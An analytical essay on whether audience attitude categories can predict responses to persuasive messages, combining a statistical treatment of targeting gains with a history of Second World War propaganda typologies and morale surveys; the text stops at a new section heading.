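# Can audience attitude categories predict responses to persuasive messages before they are deployed?

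## What does it mean to predict a response from an audience category?

Propagandists, advertisers and political campaigns have long divided their audiences into a few types, such as the loyal and the disaffected or the cautious and the adventurous. They hope to use a person's type to predict, before releasing a message, how that person will respond. Whether they can is an empirical question, but "how that person will respond" has more than one meaning, and a set of types can be very useful for one kind of forecast but useless for another.

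A propagandist needs different evidence to decide whom to target than to decide what to say to them. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, write that a propagandist picks the audience that will be most useful if it responds favourably, and that messages have more impact when they fit what people already believe. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) considers a political advertisement about vulgar behaviour that reaches everybody. Some viewers do not care about politics, some do not mind the vulgarity, and some do mind, but a different message would have moved them more. The indifferent viewers are a reason to send the advertisement elsewhere, while the viewers who do mind are a reason to write another one.

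Campaigns want to know whether audience categories predict responses because they have many messages to choose from and can pay to test them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. AI safety researchers took up the question later. They worry that language models could automate fine-grained targeting on an unprecedented scale (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly estimates the effects of ten persuasive strategies, including tailored messages and personalising questions.

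### The terms

*Appendix E*, a glossary of health communication from the US National Cancer Institute, defines an attitude roughly as a person's predisposition towards an issue, person or group, which tilts their response to it in a favourable or unfavourable direction. An audience category is a group of people sorted by attitude, personality, values or way of life to predict their behaviour. A psychographic type is an audience category based on psychological traits, values or lifestyle rather than age, sex, income or place. The same glossary lists together several purposes for dividing up a population, including understanding a group, predicting its behaviour and tailoring messages to it, but a single division may not serve them all.

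A pretest is a trial of a message on a sample, or on a stand-in panel, before the message goes out. For HIV-prevention materials, *How to Conduct Effective Pretests*, by Flanagan, Mahler and Cohen, recommends ten to twenty interviews, or two to four discussion groups of eight to ten people. In one of its sample questions for a group leader, six hypothetical participants have read a poster promoting condoms as an instruction to throw condoms away. A dozen interviews will catch a misreading like that, but they cannot measure a change of a few percentage points in what people do. The Compass for SBC, a source of guidance for health campaigns, tells practitioners that the only way to predict an audience's reaction is to test the material on actual members of the target group. If that is right, audience categories alone cannot predict the reaction.

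Analysts run a post-test after a message has gone out to find out what it did. The U.S. Army's *Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2003) treats pretests and post-tests as separate steps, though an article in the Small Wars Journal reports that product testing is often among the first things dropped in combat zones. Jowett and O'Donnell sensibly advise the analyst to look above all at the audience's behaviour, but a message does not necessarily cause the behaviour that follows it. The message effect is the change that the message causes, and measuring it requires comparing the audience with similar people who did not receive the message.

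Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated. If half the "wavering" people in a survey come out as "loyal" a week later, though nothing has happened in between, the label is a poor basis for forecasting. Validity is how far a measure captures or predicts what it is meant to. Shepard (2016) quotes the joint standards of three American professional bodies in education and psychology, which tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A typology may therefore be valid for estimating who already supports the government but invalid for deciding which leaflet to drop.

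### Three forecasts in one equation

A simple sum keeps the different forecasts apart:

response = category term + message term + interaction term + noise

The category term is the baseline level of what people in this category think or do before they receive any message. The message term is the average effect of this message over the whole audience. The interaction term is the difference between the message's effect in this category and that average. It is positive when the message works better in this category than it does overall, and negative when it works worse. Noise is everything left over, including mood, chance, measurement error, and differences among people in the same category.

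Forecasting the category term means predicting who already agrees, without considering any message. Typologies are often good at this because a category built from people's attitudes to a government will tend to predict their other attitudes to that government.

Forecasting the message term means predicting which message works best overall, which doesn't require audience categories. *Estimating treatment effect heterogeneity in randomized program evaluation* (2013) reanalysed an experiment on voter turnout and estimated that a personal visit alone raised turnout by 3.06 percentage points, while the best combination without a visit or a phone call, three mailings that appealed to civic responsibility, raised it by 1.17. A campaign can use these estimates without knowing anything about who lives at each address. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom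 Stafford suspects that campaigners miss out on a lot of persuasion at this stage because they judge advertisements by their own untypical reactions.

The interaction between message and audience category would justify sending different messages to different people, but an average effect can hide it completely. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out that an average effect of zero is compatible with large positive and negative effects in subgroups that cancel out. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes research on digital campaigns for mostly examining only average effects, and cites a field experiment that found differences between subgroups but no overall effect.

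A category can predict how far people move without predicting which message moves them further. In pooled data from two experiments, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* estimated that strong Republicans moved 5.16 points less than strong Democrats in response to messages from a language model. For human-written messages, the gap was 3.93 points in the same direction, and the two margins of error overlap almost entirely. Party therefore helped predict who would be persuaded, but it gave little reason to send the model's messages to one party and the human-written messages to the other. The relevant quantity for choosing a message is the category-by-message interaction in the strict sense, which is how much the *difference* in effect between two messages depends on the recipient's category.

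### Loyal, wavering and disaffected

Suppose a propagandist wants people in an enemy country to stay away from work and has two leaflets, A and B. Half the audience is loyal to its government, 30 percent is wavering and 20 percent is disaffected. The table gives invented figures for two cases, with effects in percentage points.

| Category | Share of audience | Baseline willingness to comply | First case: A adds | First case: B adds | Second case: A adds | Second case: B adds |
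|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 50% | 10% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wavering | 30% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Disaffected | 20% | 80% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Whole audience | 100% | 33% | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In the first case, the categories predict levels of compliance very well. If the propagandist knows someone is disaffected, he can forecast an 80 percent chance of compliance with no leaflet and 84 percent with leaflet A. But A beats B by two points in all three categories, so he should send A to everyone, and he would have made the same choice without the categories.

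The second case has the same baselines. Leaflet A now averages (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 3.4 points, and leaflet B averages (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) = 3.4 points, so the averages give no reason to prefer either leaflet. If the wavering get A and everyone else gets B, the average effect is (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 4) = 5.2 points. The extra 1.8 points come entirely from the interaction. The interaction terms for leaflet A are −1.4 for the loyal, +4.6 for the wavering and −3.4 for the disaffected. For leaflet B they are +0.6, −1.4 and +0.6.

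Leaflet B raises compliance by four percentage points in both groups. If he drops it on everyone and counts only who complies afterwards, he will see 84 percent of the disaffected comply and 14 percent of the loyal, and he could easily conclude that B works better on the disaffected. But 80 percent of the disaffected and 10 percent of the loyal would have complied without it.

The table also leaves out sampling noise, which is a serious practical problem. If the propagandist tested each leaflet on 200 wavering people, the standard error of the difference between the leaflets would be about five points, while the true difference is six. He could easily miss it, or find a difference of that size where there was none. To get 200 wavering people per leaflet from a random sample, he would need to test each leaflet on nearly 670 people. The table is also invented, so experiments are needed to measure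 how large such interactions are in practice.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers can score a forecast against actual responses in several ways, and the choice of score can determine whether a typology appears to predict well or poorly.

Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the actual order, from −1 for a complete reversal to +1 for a perfect match. A high score can mislead, depending on what the forecaster ranks. In the second case, suppose the forecaster ranks the six combinations of category and leaflet by final compliance. A forecaster who knows only the three baselines and treats the two leaflets as identical scores about 0.96, despite having no idea which leaflet to send. Ranking the leaflets' effects instead of the final compliance levels removes most of this inflation.

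The share of winners picked, meaning the share of categories in which the forecaster named the better message, is closer to the decision. With two messages, random guessing gets half of them right on average. But this score counts every miss equally. In the second case, "always send B" picks the winner in two categories out of three and "always send A" in only one, yet both rules yield 3.4 points, because the choice of leaflet matters most in the category that B gets wrong. A high score also doesn't show that the categories helped, since "always send A" picks every winner in the first case without using them.

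Error in the size of the effect is the number of points by which the forecast was off. It matters to someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but it is a poor guide to choosing between messages. In the second case, a forecaster who predicts exactly double every true effect is off by 3.3 points on average but always picks the most effective message, while one who predicts 3.4 points for every combination is off by only 2.0 points on average but has no basis for choosing.

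That leaves the gain over a simple rule that ignores categories. The researcher lets the forecast assign a message to each category, measures the average effect, and subtracts the average effect of sending everyone the single best message:

gain = average effect of the messages chosen by category − average effect of the best single message

With perfect knowledge the gain is 4 − 4 = 0 in the first case and 5.2 − 3.4 = 1.8 in the second. It can also be negative: a forecaster who got every category backwards in the second case would achieve 1.6 points, a gain of 1.6 − 3.4 = −1.8. The gain is the fairest test of the categories because it measures only what they add. Knowing the baselines doesn't raise it, and neither does having one strong message, since the simple rule has that message too. Mistakes count in proportion to the number of people affected and the size of the loss.

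But the simple rule has to be a good one. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) compared a targeted campaign against Joe Biden with advertisements assigned at random, which is a much easier comparison to beat. In the first case above, a random mixture of A and B yields 3 points, so a "targeting" scheme that sends A to everybody appears to gain a full point, even though it doesn't use the categories.

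The researcher must also score the forecast on new people. According to the 2017 work on social influence, anyone who tests enough subgroups will find one that stands out by chance, and a rule built on such subgroups looks good only in the data that produced it. An experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, described in the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, meets both conditions. The first round, with more than 23,000 participants, measured the effects of many video advertisements about two policies. In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 participants to a control group or to see the best single advertisement from the first round, one picked at random, or one that a statistical model had matched to between one and four of their characteristics. This design can show whether targeting beats the best single message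 and whether matching on four characteristics works better than matching on one (in this study it did not).

Besides a best message without targeting, Hackenburg and Margetts included a "false targeting" condition, in which the language model tailored its message to the wrong attributes. If a message tailored to the wrong attributes persuades as well as one tailored to the right ones, the persuasion did not come from matching the message to the person.

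A gain should also be judged by its practical effect. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated that messages chosen using twenty facts about each consumer would bring the average energy intensity of the light bulbs people chose to 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best uniform message. With ten facts, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87. These differences are small, but according to the study, an improvement of 0.01 can go with a cut of more than half a percent in energy use.

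Even this score depends on the messages being compared. If A and B are two wordings of the same appeal, the best possible forecaster will gain almost nothing, so a score of zero reflects the similarity of the messages as much as any fault in the categories.

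## How did wartime propagandists sort an audience they could not reach?

Propagandists in the Second World War wrote for people they could neither poll nor visit. A speaker in conversation can see the listener nod or frown, but Schramm points out in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954) that feedback in psychological warfare comes mostly as intelligence. Analysts questioned prisoners, read captured letters and diaries, collected enemy newspapers and listened to enemy radio.

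Each of these sources was biased. Prisoners had already stopped fighting, some of them willingly, and they had reasons to please the men questioning them. Diaries were probably franker, but analysts saw only the ones they happened to obtain. Soldiers' letters home had usually passed a censor. Newspapers and broadcasts were plentiful, but in Germany the government controlled them.

*A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare* (Linebarger, 1946), written for the US Army, describes a routine for analysing radio broadcasts. Monitors recorded a programme or took it down as they listened. An analyst then calculated the percentage of airtime the station gave to each subject and plotted the percentages on graph paper to show changes in emphasis. Linebarger warned that no single source could reveal a nation's morale. He also listed the five civilian audiences that propagandists commonly distinguished: home,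 allies, friendly or impartial neutrals, enemy satellites with hostile neutrals, and the enemy. The enemy group included both a Nazi official and a German who secretly despised him, so anyone who wanted to divide it further had to work out what its members thought.

Wartime propagandists could easily misjudge an audience they could not reach. In 1944, German propagandists dropped leaflets on American troops in Italy to lower their morale. According to Linebarger's *Psychological Warfare* (1948), slanted political intelligence had led the Nazis to overestimate American opposition to Roosevelt, and they mistook ordinary complaining for sedition.

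### An imagined listener

Paul Linebarger, a professor of international studies, had spent five years in American psychological warfare as a civilian and an army officer. He thought that only God knew the private thoughts of an enemy people, and that the propagandist's best substitute for that knowledge was to invent one typical member of the audience, whom he called the Propaganda Man.

The planner starts by imagining someone propaganda can reach, who may be far from average. In Linebarger's example, the statistically average Chinese farms 1.3 acres, goes to town 5.8 times a year and never reads a newspaper, so he is no use to the planner. The planner instead imagines a man who lives in a town or village, earns 2.1 times the average for his county, owns 1.7 long coats and shares a newspaper with 6.8 neighbours. Linebarger adds that a real planner should use the most common values instead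 of averages, which is sensible because an average such as 1.7 coats cannot describe a real person.

Next the planner asks regional experts about the man's life before the war, including his prejudices, the gossip he passed on, the words that disgusted him and what he believed about Americans. Then the planner studies what the man's own government is telling him. If enemy radio keeps repeating that the air-raid shelters are safe, people may have been complaining that they are flimsy. Finally the planner draws up three lists each month: what the man worries about, what the enemy's propagandists are trying to do to him, and what the planner is trying to do to him. If the planner's propaganda fits the man's real life and undermines the enemy's, Linebarger expects gloom, confusion and willingness to surrender to grow month by month.

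This forecast would be very hard to prove wrong because it has no numbers and no date, and the planner who invented the man also decides whether the lists fit him. Linebarger thought commanders could estimate, within limits, how surrender leaflets would affect a unit that was cut off and beyond rescue. But he thought no one could calculate in advance, "except by hunch", the results of strategic propaganda, which was aimed at a whole country over a long period.

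Picturing a particular man reading the leaflet can still help a planner notice that it uses a word he would find offensive or assumes a grievance he doesn't have. But Propaganda Man is a single imagined reader, so picturing him can't reveal which people in the audience need a different leaflet.

Linebarger also gave a reason to doubt that attitudes are the best basis for sorting an audience. He wrote that an audience's vulnerability to propaganda depends most commonly on its objective situation, and that propagandists on both sides targeted troops who were retreating, cut off, suffering heavy losses or politically disaffected. Of these conditions, only political disaffection is an attitude. If he was right, the military situation of troops might predict surrenders better than their attitudes do.

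### Grading prisoners by their politics

The British army psychiatrist Henry Dicks interviewed German prisoners of war and graded them by their attitude to the regime as convinced Nazis, believers with reservations, unpolitical, passive opponents or active opponents. He also looked for personality traits that went with Nazi belief, which makes his scheme an early attempt at a psychographic typology.

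A scale like this is a large improvement on treating "the Germans" as a single audience. An analyst can use it to estimate how much of an army is beyond persuasion and how much already agrees with the enemy. However, it measures only baseline attitudes. It may well predict correctly that convinced Nazis will resist Allied propaganda and opponents of the regime will welcome it, but that doesn't help anyone choose between leaflets.

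The scale's results also depend on who gets captured. Suppose convinced Nazis make up a fifth of a unit and are half as likely as their comrades to be taken alive. They will be only a ninth of the prisoners, and an analyst who treats the prisoners' grades as the unit's will think the unit much less committed to Nazism than it is. The bias could run the other way if convinced Nazis were concentrated in the units that the Allies happened to overrun.

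Timing was a further problem, because an interviewer could grade a man only after capture. His grade might help explain what he had done, but only in hindsight. To forecast how soldiers still in the line would behave, an analyst had to assume that they resembled the prisoners. A fairer test would have been to grade prisoners first, write down how each grade would react to several leaflets, and then show them the leaflets, though this would still have tested men who were safe and fed rather than soldiers in the line.

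American psychologists working for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and for other bodies studied the nature of Nazism, Hitler's personality, the German national character and how Germans were reacting to the war. Hoffman writes in *American Psychologists and Wartime Research on Germany, 1941-1945* that this work advanced personality and social psychology but was not uniformly successful.

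### The potential waverer

Martin Herz wrote leaflets and interrogated prisoners for the American Fifth Army in Italy, and later became chief leaflet writer at Eisenhower's headquarters. In *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (1949), he describes his target as the "marginal man", a soldier who distrusts the enemy's propaganda but doesn't fully believe his own side's either. This soldier despairs of victory and fights without determination. He would say that he will never surrender, but he might let himself be captured if the situation were hopeless.

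Herz divided his audience into three groups: fanatics, potential waverers and men already waiting to desert. He wrote only for the waverers. Addressing fanatics would waste the leaflet and put off its other readers. Men set on deserting would welcome any Allied message, but a blunt call to desert would offend the waverers, who needed more than one small push.

This is a more useful kind of forecast than Dicks's scale provides, because it predicts how the effect of a message will differ between categories. But it gives no reason to send different leaflets to different men. If fanatics ignore both leaflets, deserters welcome both, and waverers respond only to the restrained one, then the restrained leaflet is at least as good in every group. The categories still help the writer decide what to write. He couldn't sort the readers anyway, because a leaflet dropped on a trench reaches everybody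 in it. Much of Herz's argument is about the damage a message does when the wrong people read it.

One of the leaflets Herz considered most successful shows how to write for the marginal man. It acknowledged that the German soldier was brave, but said bravery could not make up for a shortage of tanks, planes and artillery. It contained no politics and didn't overpraise captivity. The front told the reader that the decision was his, and the back explained how to surrender. Herz theorized that an enemy will agree with you on at most one point at a time, so the writer should start from something the enemy already believes. In this leaflet, it was the belief that the Germans were being beaten by superior equipment, not better soldiers.

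Herz had more evidence for checking his forecasts than Linebarger's planner did. His team counted the leaflets found on prisoners, asked what the men remembered, and read captured comments by German commanders, and he says they confirmed and refined their principles as they went. But they could not check one part of their central claim about the three groups. They gave up outright appeals to desert "on the assumption" that deserters needed no urging and waverers would take offence, so they could not observe whether such appeals did put waverers off.

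His best evidence on that point is a Soviet leaflet campaign during the first winter in front of Moscow. He writes that leaflets calling on German soldiers to overthrow Hitler visibly stiffened their morale, a claim based partly on what he heard from Austrian Communists who had worked on the campaign. The evidence is suggestive, but the leaflets demanded revolution, which is much more than desertion, and the comparison is across different fronts and years.

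In another of Herz's cases, propagandists identified an attitude correctly but mispredicted the response. At the Anzio beachhead in February 1944, German propagandists reasoned that British troops, who had taken the worst of the offensive, would resent the Americans for having an easier time. Herz thinks they were right about the resentment. The Germans dropped leaflets to inflame it, but British officers reported that the two armies became closer. Herz noticed something similar among Germans, many of whom considered the war a mistake or even a crime but still resented an enemy's insults to Hitler. A propagandist using a scale from Nazi to anti-Nazi might have considered such a man a promising target, but could not have predicted from his position on the scale that he would resent the insult.

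### Japanese morale and national character

Alexander Leighton, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, headed the Foreign Morale Analysis Division, which served the Office of War Information and US military intelligence. Its staff used prisoners' testimony, captured papers, and Japanese publications and broadcasts to judge Japanese morale, and concluded that it was uneven and falling. This implied that some Japanese would listen to an argument for giving up, and that more would as time went on.

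Many people who fought Japan expected Japanese morale to hold. According to Porter (2010), in *Paper Bullets*, Britain's psychological warfare staff in Burma saw overwhelming evidence that the Japanese soldier was most likely to fight to the bitter end, and thought that leaflets impressed only a tiny portion of the troops. The Division's judgement that morale was falling is worth more than it might seem, because a well-informed ally disagreed, whereas such a judgement about a losing country is normally safe to make.

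The Division also wrote down its conclusions during the war, so they were not merely hindsight. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's postwar interviews in Japan later provided a way to check them. If the interviews matched the conclusions, that would support the Division's reading of the baseline level of morale, but it would not isolate the effect of any leaflet or broadcast, because defeats, hunger and bombing were also lowering morale.

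A much earlier forecast about Japanese soldiers has a similar strength and the same limit. In 1935 Bonner Fellers, who later ran psychological warfare for General Douglas MacArthur, wrote a study of the Japanese soldier's psychology. Porter calls the study prescient because it predicted the suicide attacks that came years later. But Fellers was predicting what Japanese soldiers would do in a desperate war, not how they would respond to a message.

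The foreword to Muramatsu's *Japan* (1949) traces a series of American wartime publications on Japanese national character, directly or indirectly, to research by the anthropologist Ruth Benedict and her colleagues in Leighton's Division. Researchers who study national character look for a pattern of upbringing and values that the members of a nation share. The Division also called Japanese morale "uneven", which points to differences among the Japanese, so it was producing two rather different kinds of description.

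The best-known example of the approach in Linebarger's book is the work of Geoffrey Gorer, a British anthropologist who had never been closer to Japan than Indochina. Gorer began by asking how Japanese parents weaned, toilet-trained and disciplined a child in its first forty-odd months. He concluded that children learned to defer to everyone above them and bully those below, and that this inevitably produced adults who were arrogant and timid, insanely brave, and cruel to the foreigners they feared. He also claimed that the Japanese classed nations as male, meaning fierce and likely to hit back, or female, meaning peaceful and open to bullying. His account implies fairly directly that propaganda that sounds conciliatory will invite contempt.

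The objection to this account is that it treats seventy million people as if they were one person. It infers adult character from child-rearing without allowing for class, region, education, age or the experience of losing a war. Evidence cannot disprove it, since a list of traits that includes both timidity and insane bravery will fit a man who surrenders and a man who charges. Because it puts a whole nation into a single category, a propagandist cannot use it to decide which Japanese to address.

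Porter's history suggests that American analysts overgeneralised most about Japanese society and its leaders. He finds that they became steadily more discriminating about the Japanese army, and learned that many soldiers didn't fit the stereotype of the hardened warrior. When the same people wrote about Japanese society and its leaders, they fell back on the idea of a timeless, uniform culture of superstitious and malleable minds. Porter explains the difference partly by the analysts having a good deal of contact with Japanese soldiers but much less with Japanese society, where they filled the gaps with what they already believed. American policy interests also played a part.

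Linebarger, who had worked with Gorer, defended the national-character analysts. He called Gorer's extrapolations bold but permissible, and reported that they had held up when examined by experts who had lived in Japan for a long time. Gorer's portrait gave planners a believable person to address, whereas earlier portraits by missionaries, diplomats, soldiers and journalists had contradicted one another. Linebarger's most striking evidence was that Japan's own propaganda films seemed to appeal to exactly the man Gorer had described.

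A planner must write for somebody, and a coherent guess may be better than six inconsistent ones, but the reply is weak evidence that the guess was accurate. Linebarger says it was uncanny to see the films after reading Gorer, but a viewer who already has the theory in mind will find it on the screen. Nobody is reported to have written down what the films would contain before watching them, which makes the defence of Gorer the clearest case of hindsight among these schemes. The experts' approval is better evidence, but it shows only that the portrait matched what foreigners who knew Japan already thought. None of this tests whether Japanese readers responded better to leaflets written with Gorer's help.

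### Checking inferences from Nazi broadcasts

A related kind of wartime work, propaganda analysis, has come much closer to being properly checked. During the war, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) studied German radio and press output to infer Nazi propaganda strategy and the policy behind it. The political scientist Alexander George later reviewed the unit's record. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) addresses how to predict an opponent's next move from his propaganda, and in 1959 George published a book on the FCC's work.

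Alexander George reconstructed the analysts' reasoning in twenty case studies and compared their inferences with German records that came to light after the war, according to the CIA's book review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. The questions included whether Germany would launch an offensive against Russia in 1943 and whether the Nazis expected an Allied second front in 1942. The analysts had not seen these records when they made their inferences, so George could mark each inference right or wrong.

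The score unavoidably leaves out inferences that could not be scored. This probably makes the analysts look more accurate than they were, because an inference too vague for any document to contradict is excluded instead of counted as a failure.

George's cases also show that the method's success depended on assumptions about how propagandists treated their audience. When the Germans promised their public retaliation with secret weapons, British analysts asked whether the weapons existed. They assumed that Nazi propagandists would not deliberately mislead the German people about German power, and concluded that a weapon of some sort was real. They then reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not raise hopes too long before he could satisfy them. They put the maximum at about three months and used it to estimate when the weapon was due. The FCC's analysts did less well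 on the same question.

They also had trouble with the Allied landings in North Africa. Unlike the British, they had no instructions to look for signs of German concern about the region, so they kept looking for signs that Germany feared an invasion across the Channel or in northern Europe. George also discusses a more basic limit. An enemy may choose not to prepare the public for an action at all, in which case an analyst who relies on propaganda to predict that action will find nothing.

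He cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could serve as a diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could improve. None of the four audience schemes has support this strong, and this support doesn't transfer to them. A government's plans help shape its broadcasts, so an analyst can infer the plans from the broadcasts and may later be able to check the inference against the government's files. But the audience doesn't write the broadcasts, so an analyst forecasting its response has to predict how a great many people will behave after a message that nobody has sent yet, and no archive records what those people would have done without it.

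Linebarger's example of the air-raid shelters shows how much inferring an audience's attitudes differs from predicting its response to a message. An analyst might correctly infer from the radio that the German government was worried about public confidence in the shelters. If he also assumed that the government understood its own people, he might correctly infer that they were frightened. He would still not know whether a leaflet about the shelters would make workers leave the city or turn them against whoever had dropped it, as happened with the leaflets at Anzio.

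## How reliable are measures of morale and attitude?

Anyone who forecasts behaviour from an attitude has to measure both, and random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The English psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the attitude measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Because a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the expected observed correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose a morale questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and a record of days absent from work has one of 0.6. The maximum is then √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65, even if morale alone determines absence. If the true correlation is a more realistic 0.5, the analyst should expect to observe about 0.32.

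Changes in attitude are harder to measure than levels, which is a problem for studying the effects of messages. Subtracting a person's first answer from their second removes much of what is stable about them but keeps the errors from both interviews. Suppose an analyst questions the same people twice, the answers have a reliability of 0.7 and the same spread each time, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5. The reliability of the change is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

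Measurement error affects averages less than individual scores, because individual errors partly cancel out. A questionnaire too unreliable for sorting individual soldiers may be good enough for comparing companies or towns.

Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a worker reports both his enthusiasm and his attendance, a wish to look good will inflate both answers, and the correlation may be too high.

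A further problem is that people disagree about what morale is. Manning, in *Morale and Cohesion in Military Psychiatry*, contrasts a US Army manual that defines morale as how a soldier feels with older definitions that tie it to a group's purpose. Alexander Leighton, who ran the wartime analysis of Japanese morale, defined it as a group's capacity to pull together consistently. Manning himself defines it as the enthusiasm and persistence with which a member takes part in the group's prescribed activities. That definition is sensible for an army, but it makes some forecasts circular. An analyst who uses it cannot claim to have discovered that people with high morale persist at work, because persistence is part of the definition.

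### Asking prisoners about Hitler

The Allies questioned German prisoners throughout the campaign in western Europe, so they could follow opinion over time. Two intelligence officers, Gurfein and Janowitz, summarised the results in *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale* (1946), which is excerpted in *Ideological Motivations of German Soldiers*. They concluded that Hitler kept the loyalty of more than half his army through the defeats of 1944 and until March 1945, two months before the war in Europe ended. Many soldiers who had given up hope of victory fought on, partly out of devotion to him. Belief in secret weapons also helped sustain them.

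Because the prisoners' loyalty was stable, Gurfein and Janowitz thought a direct attack on Hitler was less likely to succeed than an appeal that left ideology out. That loyalty is only indirect evidence for their forecast about messages.

Janowitz also co-wrote the best-known argument that ideology mattered little. In 1948 he and Shils argued that the German infantryman's relations with the men in his own company, his "primary group", explained much of why he fought, why he surrendered, and why he responded to one appeal and not another. If they were right, a propagandist should sort soldiers by the condition of their unit before sorting them by their politics.

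The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a man can sincerely trust Hitler and still keep fighting mainly because he doesn't want to desert his friends. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, points out that Shils and Janowitz qualified their thesis by allowing for a hard core of fervent Nazis and for a widespread belief in Hitler's good intentions that lasted until quite late in the war.

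The historian Omer Bartov later objected that the fighting, above all in Russia, killed and scattered men too quickly for primary groups to survive. He argued that the soldiers' ideological beliefs must therefore have held the army together. Casualty figures support his objection about primary groups. One corporal whom Fritz quotes reported losses of 75 percent in his company. But heavy losses don't prove that ideology was responsible, because soldiers can form new attachments to replacements, and fear, training and good leadership can also hold an army together. Elliot Chodoff had already proposed a compromise, in which ideology motivates men before combat and loyalty to the group motivates them during it.

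The prisoner polls cannot settle this dispute over whether loyalty to Hitler kept soldiers in combat, because they covered only men who had stopped fighting. An analyst needs to compare soldiers who surrendered with soldiers who didn't. Henry Dicks's typology of prisoners has the same limitation.

The usual biases of prisoner evidence also affect estimates of loyalty. "More than half" may be too low if loyal men were less likely to surrender or if prisoners tried to please their captors. It may be too high if prisoners overstated their loyalty because they feared the convinced Nazis in their camp more than the interrogator.

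A later poll illustrates how far prisoners' answers can shift in captivity. According to *War Prisoners*, a press report of 1946, the US War Department polled 22,153 German prisoners from camps across America and classed about 33 percent as definitely anti-Nazi and in favour of democracy. It estimated that the share had been 13 percent before the Army's re-education programme began. The programme may have changed some minds, but Germany had also lost the war, and the prisoners had had plenty of time to learn which answers their captors wanted. Without a comparison group outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of the 20-point rise was due to re-education.

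### Morale under bombing

When American researchers reached Germany in 1945, they had a chance to avoid the bias of captive samples. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) is based mainly on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 communities in the American, British and French zones of occupation. Some of the communities had never been bombed, while others had been hit by tens of thousands of tons of bombs.

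The researchers measured morale in two ways. Psychologists and social scientists read 500 of the interviews in full and judged each person's morale overall. The researchers also built an index by choosing particular answers that suggested high or low morale, such as whether someone had been willing to surrender or trusted the leadership, and adding up the credits. The index is easier to repeat, since two clerks adding the same credits should reach the same total. Someone reading the whole interview can consider remarks that the index misses, but the result depends more on the reader.

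Readers judged that 32 percent of Germans had high morale at the start of the war, 51 percent moderate and 17 percent low. By the end, the figures were 6, 16 and 78 percent. Nobody interviewed these people in 1939, so the starting figures come from what they said in June and July 1945, when Germany had lost and foreign armies occupied the country. People in that position have good reasons to remember having had doubts all along, so morale may have started higher than the figures suggest.

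The United States Strategic Bombing Survey used two questionnaires, one mostly about bombing and one mostly about the war in general, and warned that the wording and setting of a question could change the percentage of people who gave a particular answer. It therefore trusted comparisons between groups who had answered the same question more than the percentages themselves. The same approach suits any morale survey, because a constant bias towards gloomy answers will distort the percentages in every town but may leave the difference between two towns roughly intact.

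Some answers could be compared with records. The interviews implied that bombing had destroyed about 1,865,000 German homes, close to the estimate of 1,960,000 from the government's own statistics. The companion study of Japan, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), was much less accurate. It used interviews to estimate that air attacks had killed about 900,000 people, but official Japanese sources suggested about 330,000. Deaths are rare compared with damaged houses, and a survey can easily count the same victim through several relatives, so an error of this size doesn't prove that the answers about morale were equally bad. But it does show that a large sample and a careful design did not guarantee accuracy, even about facts.

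Political categories predicted German morale well. Party members and other believers in Nazism had higher morale than everyone else until the end. Their convictions, along with a personal stake in victory, were more closely related to the determination to hold out than anything else the researchers examined. On some measures, though, Nazis' morale started higher and fell as much as other people's, or more. Ideology therefore predicted the baseline level of morale better than it predicted the effect of bombing.

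Low morale had only modest effects on what Germans did. Industrial productivity fell only somewhat, because the regime kept most people working at a routine level. Terror and propaganda also helped stop discontent from turning into serious subversion. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested roughly one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Behaviour that endangered the war effort became widespread only in the last months of the war, when Germany faced defeat, invasion and economic collapse at once. Even an accurate measure of morale in early 1944 would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting revolt during most of the following year.

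The Japanese study compares morale with conduct more directly. About three in five members of the labour force admitted missing at least a day's work during the war months of 1945, and about two in five admitted missing more than 14 days. The workers with the highest morale seem to have missed the least work, but among everyone else the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no discernible relation between morale and absence.

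One reason is that absence was a poor measure of willingness to work. People most often said they had missed work because they were ill, and next because they had to provide for their families. Others couldn't work because of wrecked factories, broken transport or a lack of materials. Professionals, managers and officials probably had the lowest morale, perhaps because they knew more about the military losses, but manual workers were absent more than any other occupational group.

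### From training camp to Normandy

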